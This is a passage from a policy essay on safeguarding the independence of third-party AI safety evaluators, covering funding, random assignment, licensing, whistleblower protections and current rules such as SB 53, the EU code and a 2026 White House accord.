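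Deadlines prevent a company from delaying a report indefinitely. The Forum's signatories want any redaction process to have a time limit. The EU code of practice already limits how long a company can delay findings from independent evaluators of released models, normally to 30 business days.

Transluce can take disputes over redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which keeps the decision somewhat separate from the staff whose work is under review. A stronger rule would let someone outside the company settle these disputes, such as a retired judge with permission to read the evidence.

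### Guaranteed access and legal protection

Publication rights protect an evaluator's independence less if the company can end the relationship after a harsh report. If a contract grants access for three years and lets the company cancel only for misconduct, the evaluator can publish a critical report in the first year without losing access. The pressure to soften criticism returns as renewal approaches. A single non-renewable term would remove that pressure, but it would also mean replacing an evaluator that had learned the company's systems.

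Evaluators also need protection from lawsuits and from having their accounts closed. In the EU code, companies promise not to take legal or technical retaliation against independent evaluators of released models, provided that the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that experts at a workshop held by Stanford, MIT and Princeton also called for legal protections. But a promise not to retaliate does little to protect an evaluator when a company declines to invite it again and gives no reason, just as Anthropic gave no reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 from AISI.

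Public authorities can have a firmer right, such as the European Commission's power to demand access to a model. The Future of Life Institute (2026) reported in April that draft rules would define this access to include the model's weights, the computers it runs on and every level of access the company's employees have. The institute supported the draft partly because a precise definition would make long court battles less likely.

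Companies can reasonably object that each new evaluator is another target for thieves. METR (2026) described two incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

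Evaluators can limit the damage from a leak by restricting who knows what. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with details of unreleased models at the most restricted end. Embedding evaluators in the company should reduce the risk further, because they can work on its premises and devices without taking models or documents away. Security is therefore a stronger reason to avoid sending confidential material to outside evaluators than to refuse them access on site.

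### Letting someone else choose and pay

If several companies pay into a common fund, no single company controls an evaluator's income. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes such a fund, called the AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. But the Forum's members are frontier developers, so the companies being tested would help set up the fund. If contributions were voluntary, members could also stop paying.

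A compulsory levy would avoid that. A levy of 0.1% on companies' combined annual revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year, more than the estimated budget of Britain's AISI. Anthropic, which prefers pooled or government money to paying evaluators directly, plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, according to EconoTimes.

Changing who pays evaluators is not enough to make them independent if the company still chooses them. The Gujarat pollution trial therefore paid auditors from a central fund and assigned them to plants at random.

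The earlier example of five honest evaluators who differ in strictness shows how much the choice matters. The table gives the average error in their risk estimates under different rules.

| Who chooses from the five | Average underestimate of the risk, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| The company picks the most lenient | 1.16 |
| The company picks the two most lenient and averages them | 0.83 |
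| A public body picks at random after the company has rejected the strictest | 0.29 |
| A public body picks at random | 0 |

Hiring a second evaluator helps much less than taking the choice of evaluator away from the company. If the company can reject even one evaluator without giving a reason, some bias returns. Companies do need some way to object to a person who is a security risk. OpenAI, for example, can screen Transluce's embedded staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A public body could require companies to give a reason of this kind for any rejection and prove it.

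A second evaluator is more useful if it examines the same question as the first. OpenAI gave its four assessors largely separate subjects, which covers more topics but makes it unlikely that one team will find another's mistakes. Having two teams test the same saved model would cost more, but they could check each other's results.

A government that assigns evaluators can choose them for political reasons. Drawing names at random from a published list would make this harder, but officials would still control who was on the list.

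### Checking the auditors

Licensing would keep out unqualified evaluators and allow a regulator to remove dishonest ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of auditors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and could gain from such rules. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that a credible market would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Auditors would benefit from this too, but the argument is sound because thorough tests cost more and customers can't easily tell which tests are thorough.

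The threat of losing a licence deters evaluators from softening reports only if someone checks the reports. Suppose softening a report is worth $400,000 to an evaluator, a second team repeats 20% of evaluations, and each repeat exposes half of the softened reports. The chance of being caught is then 10%, so the penalty must cost the evaluator more than $4 million to be a deterrent. Losing a licence could easily cost that much, while a small fine would not.

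Repeat tests also require common methods. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, said in October that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare and that reproducing a test may require the model's weights. Unless the second team has the same model version, tools and computing budget, a different result may reflect only a different set-up.

Legal liability is another way to discourage dishonesty, because evaluators would have to pay damages for negligent reports. But someone harmed by a model is much more likely to sue over false reassurance than a company is to sue over a false alarm, so liability would push evaluators to err on the side of caution. It could also drive out small nonprofits that can't afford the insurance, unless the law capped damages.

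A licensing body can become too close to the firms it regulates. In 2002, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The accounting firm KPMG later hired some of the board's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A licensing body for AI evaluators would need a waiting period before its staff could join the firms they inspect, and it should choose its repeat tests at the last moment. KPMG would have had no reason to steal the lists if inspections did not matter, so the scandal is not a good argument against them.

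Licensing can also increase the pressure on evaluators. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, originally offered developers some protection from lawsuits if a state-approved private body certified them. That protection would give developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient body, much as banks shopped for favorable credit ratings. A state that offered such a benefit for certification would also need to assign the certifier.

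### Protection for staff who report problems

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk to:

- the state attorney general or a federal authority
- a manager
- a colleague with the power to investigate.

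Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. If an employee goes to court and shows that their report contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. This matters because a company can usually find another reason for the punishment, such as a breach of confidentiality.

The law has gaps that affect evaluations. It covers only employees with particular duties, so an engineer in another department might not be protected, and an outside evaluator would not be. Evaluators are also not on the list of people who can receive a protected report, so an employee who took a concern straight to METR could not rely on this part of the law. Yet one of the researchers dismissed by OpenAI said the company's objection was to contact with METR. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a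 federal bill from May 2025, proposed to cover contractors as well as employees.

In Europe, general whistleblower protections extend to people who report breaches of the AI Act. Under the code of practice, one sign of a healthy company culture is that the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

A company could close much of the remaining gap by contract. It could publish a list of subjects that any employee may discuss with an embedded evaluator without permission, and promise not to ask who did so. In its letter, the Forum asks for "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff", which is hard while the company has to approve people in advance. The exceptions, such as customers' data and passwords, would be few enough for employees to know when they were breaking a rule.

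### Independence for government testers

Government evaluators need more protection from politicians than from companies. A law could give a body such as AISI or CAISI a fixed term for its director, funding for several years and a duty to publish its findings.

Britain already has some of these safeguards for economic forecasts. By law, the Office for Budget Responsibility must produce forecasts at least twice a year, and a committee of MPs must consent to the appointment or dismissal of its leaders. In the United States, the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, has a 15-year term and works for Congress. Because the president cannot dismiss the head of that office, Congress is worth considering as the parent body for an AI testing agency that has to publish findings the White House may dislike.

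A fixed term does not always protect officials inside the executive branch. In May 2025, President Trump removed the vice chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent accident investigator, before his term ended. A government can also leave a post empty, as CAISI's has been since July, or cut an agency's budget.

A duty to publish evaluations needs an exception for details that would help attackers, but officials could use that exception to hide whole evaluations. To prevent this, the law could require a public list of every model tested, a short published conclusion on each within a fixed time, and a full version of each evaluation for a committee of legislators. Readers would then notice if, for example, the list had twenty models but the published conclusions covered only the ten foreign ones.

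These safeguards do not give a public body access to models for testing, so AISI would also need a legal right of access before statutory independence made much difference to its work.

### What companies must do now

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The companies later agreed on the following dates, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

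- **By December 31, 2026**, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By January 31, 2027**, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Under the Accord, the company chooses the auditor, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The Accord also does not define who is qualified to audit or what independence requires. Desai points out that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality, and that an auditor who helped design the controls would deserve particular scrutiny.

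Anthropic and OpenAI have each linked their existing evaluators to the Accord, so they may not need to hire new ones. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering turning the commitments into binding rules.

SB 53 is already law in California. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes its approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims. A large developer must publish its safety framework. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. But the law does not require an outside audit, so a company can comply by reporting that no outsider was involved.

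New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and Singer and colleagues argue that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation system. News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, although lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do.

Under the EU code, the company selects its external evaluators. The AI Act separately lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out its own evaluation.

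| Rule | Legal force | Who chooses the evaluator | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | The company | No definition of independence and no date for finishing |
| California's SB 53 | Law | The company, if it uses one | Disclosure only, with no required audit |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty | The company | Exceptions for similar models and for a lack of qualified evaluators |
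| Commission evaluations under the EU AI Act | Law | The Commission | The Commission has to decide to start one |

Only the last of these takes the choice of evaluator away from the company. The Commission has a small staff and many models to watch, so companies will probably still select the evaluators for most evaluations in Europe.

### The shortage of evaluators and the credibility of audits

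Requiring more evaluations could overload a small field. METR is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and six companies need auditors by the end of the year. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's autumn assessment of research speed at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews.

Doing the same at six companies twice a year would take about seven full-time people. Covering five subjects of that size would take about 37, more than METR's whole technical staff. The shortage is therefore a good reason to introduce requirements gradually, starting with the largest companies and the most serious risks. But even 37 people is a small number for an industry of this size to train.

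Companies can also divide the work between technical evaluators, who know how models behave, and professional auditors, who know how to check whether an organisation follows its own procedures. Desai argues that neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's job. The American accountants' institute and an AI insurance company have begun to offer a joint service that combines an ordinary audit of controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. If accountants checked records and access logs, the few people who can test a frontier model would have more time to do so.

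The more serious objection is that an audit can make a company look safer than it is. Customers may read a favourable report on one narrow subject as approval of the whole model. Gyges goes further, arguing that presenting METR as a meaningful check on Anthropic looks like an attempt to evade real oversight. METR's public criticism of Anthropic's risk reports is evidence against this, but those reports could not stop a release, and many readers would not realise that from the word "evaluator".

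Evaluators can reduce the misunderstanding by describing what they could not examine. Apollo and Transluce have secured the right to do this at OpenAI, and Transluce will also list the access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. A company that cites an evaluation in advertising or investor documents should have to include those limits beside the favourable conclusion. The Accord has no such rule, so a company could hire a firm to check only its paperwork by December 31 and still announce that an external auditor was reviewing the safety of its models.
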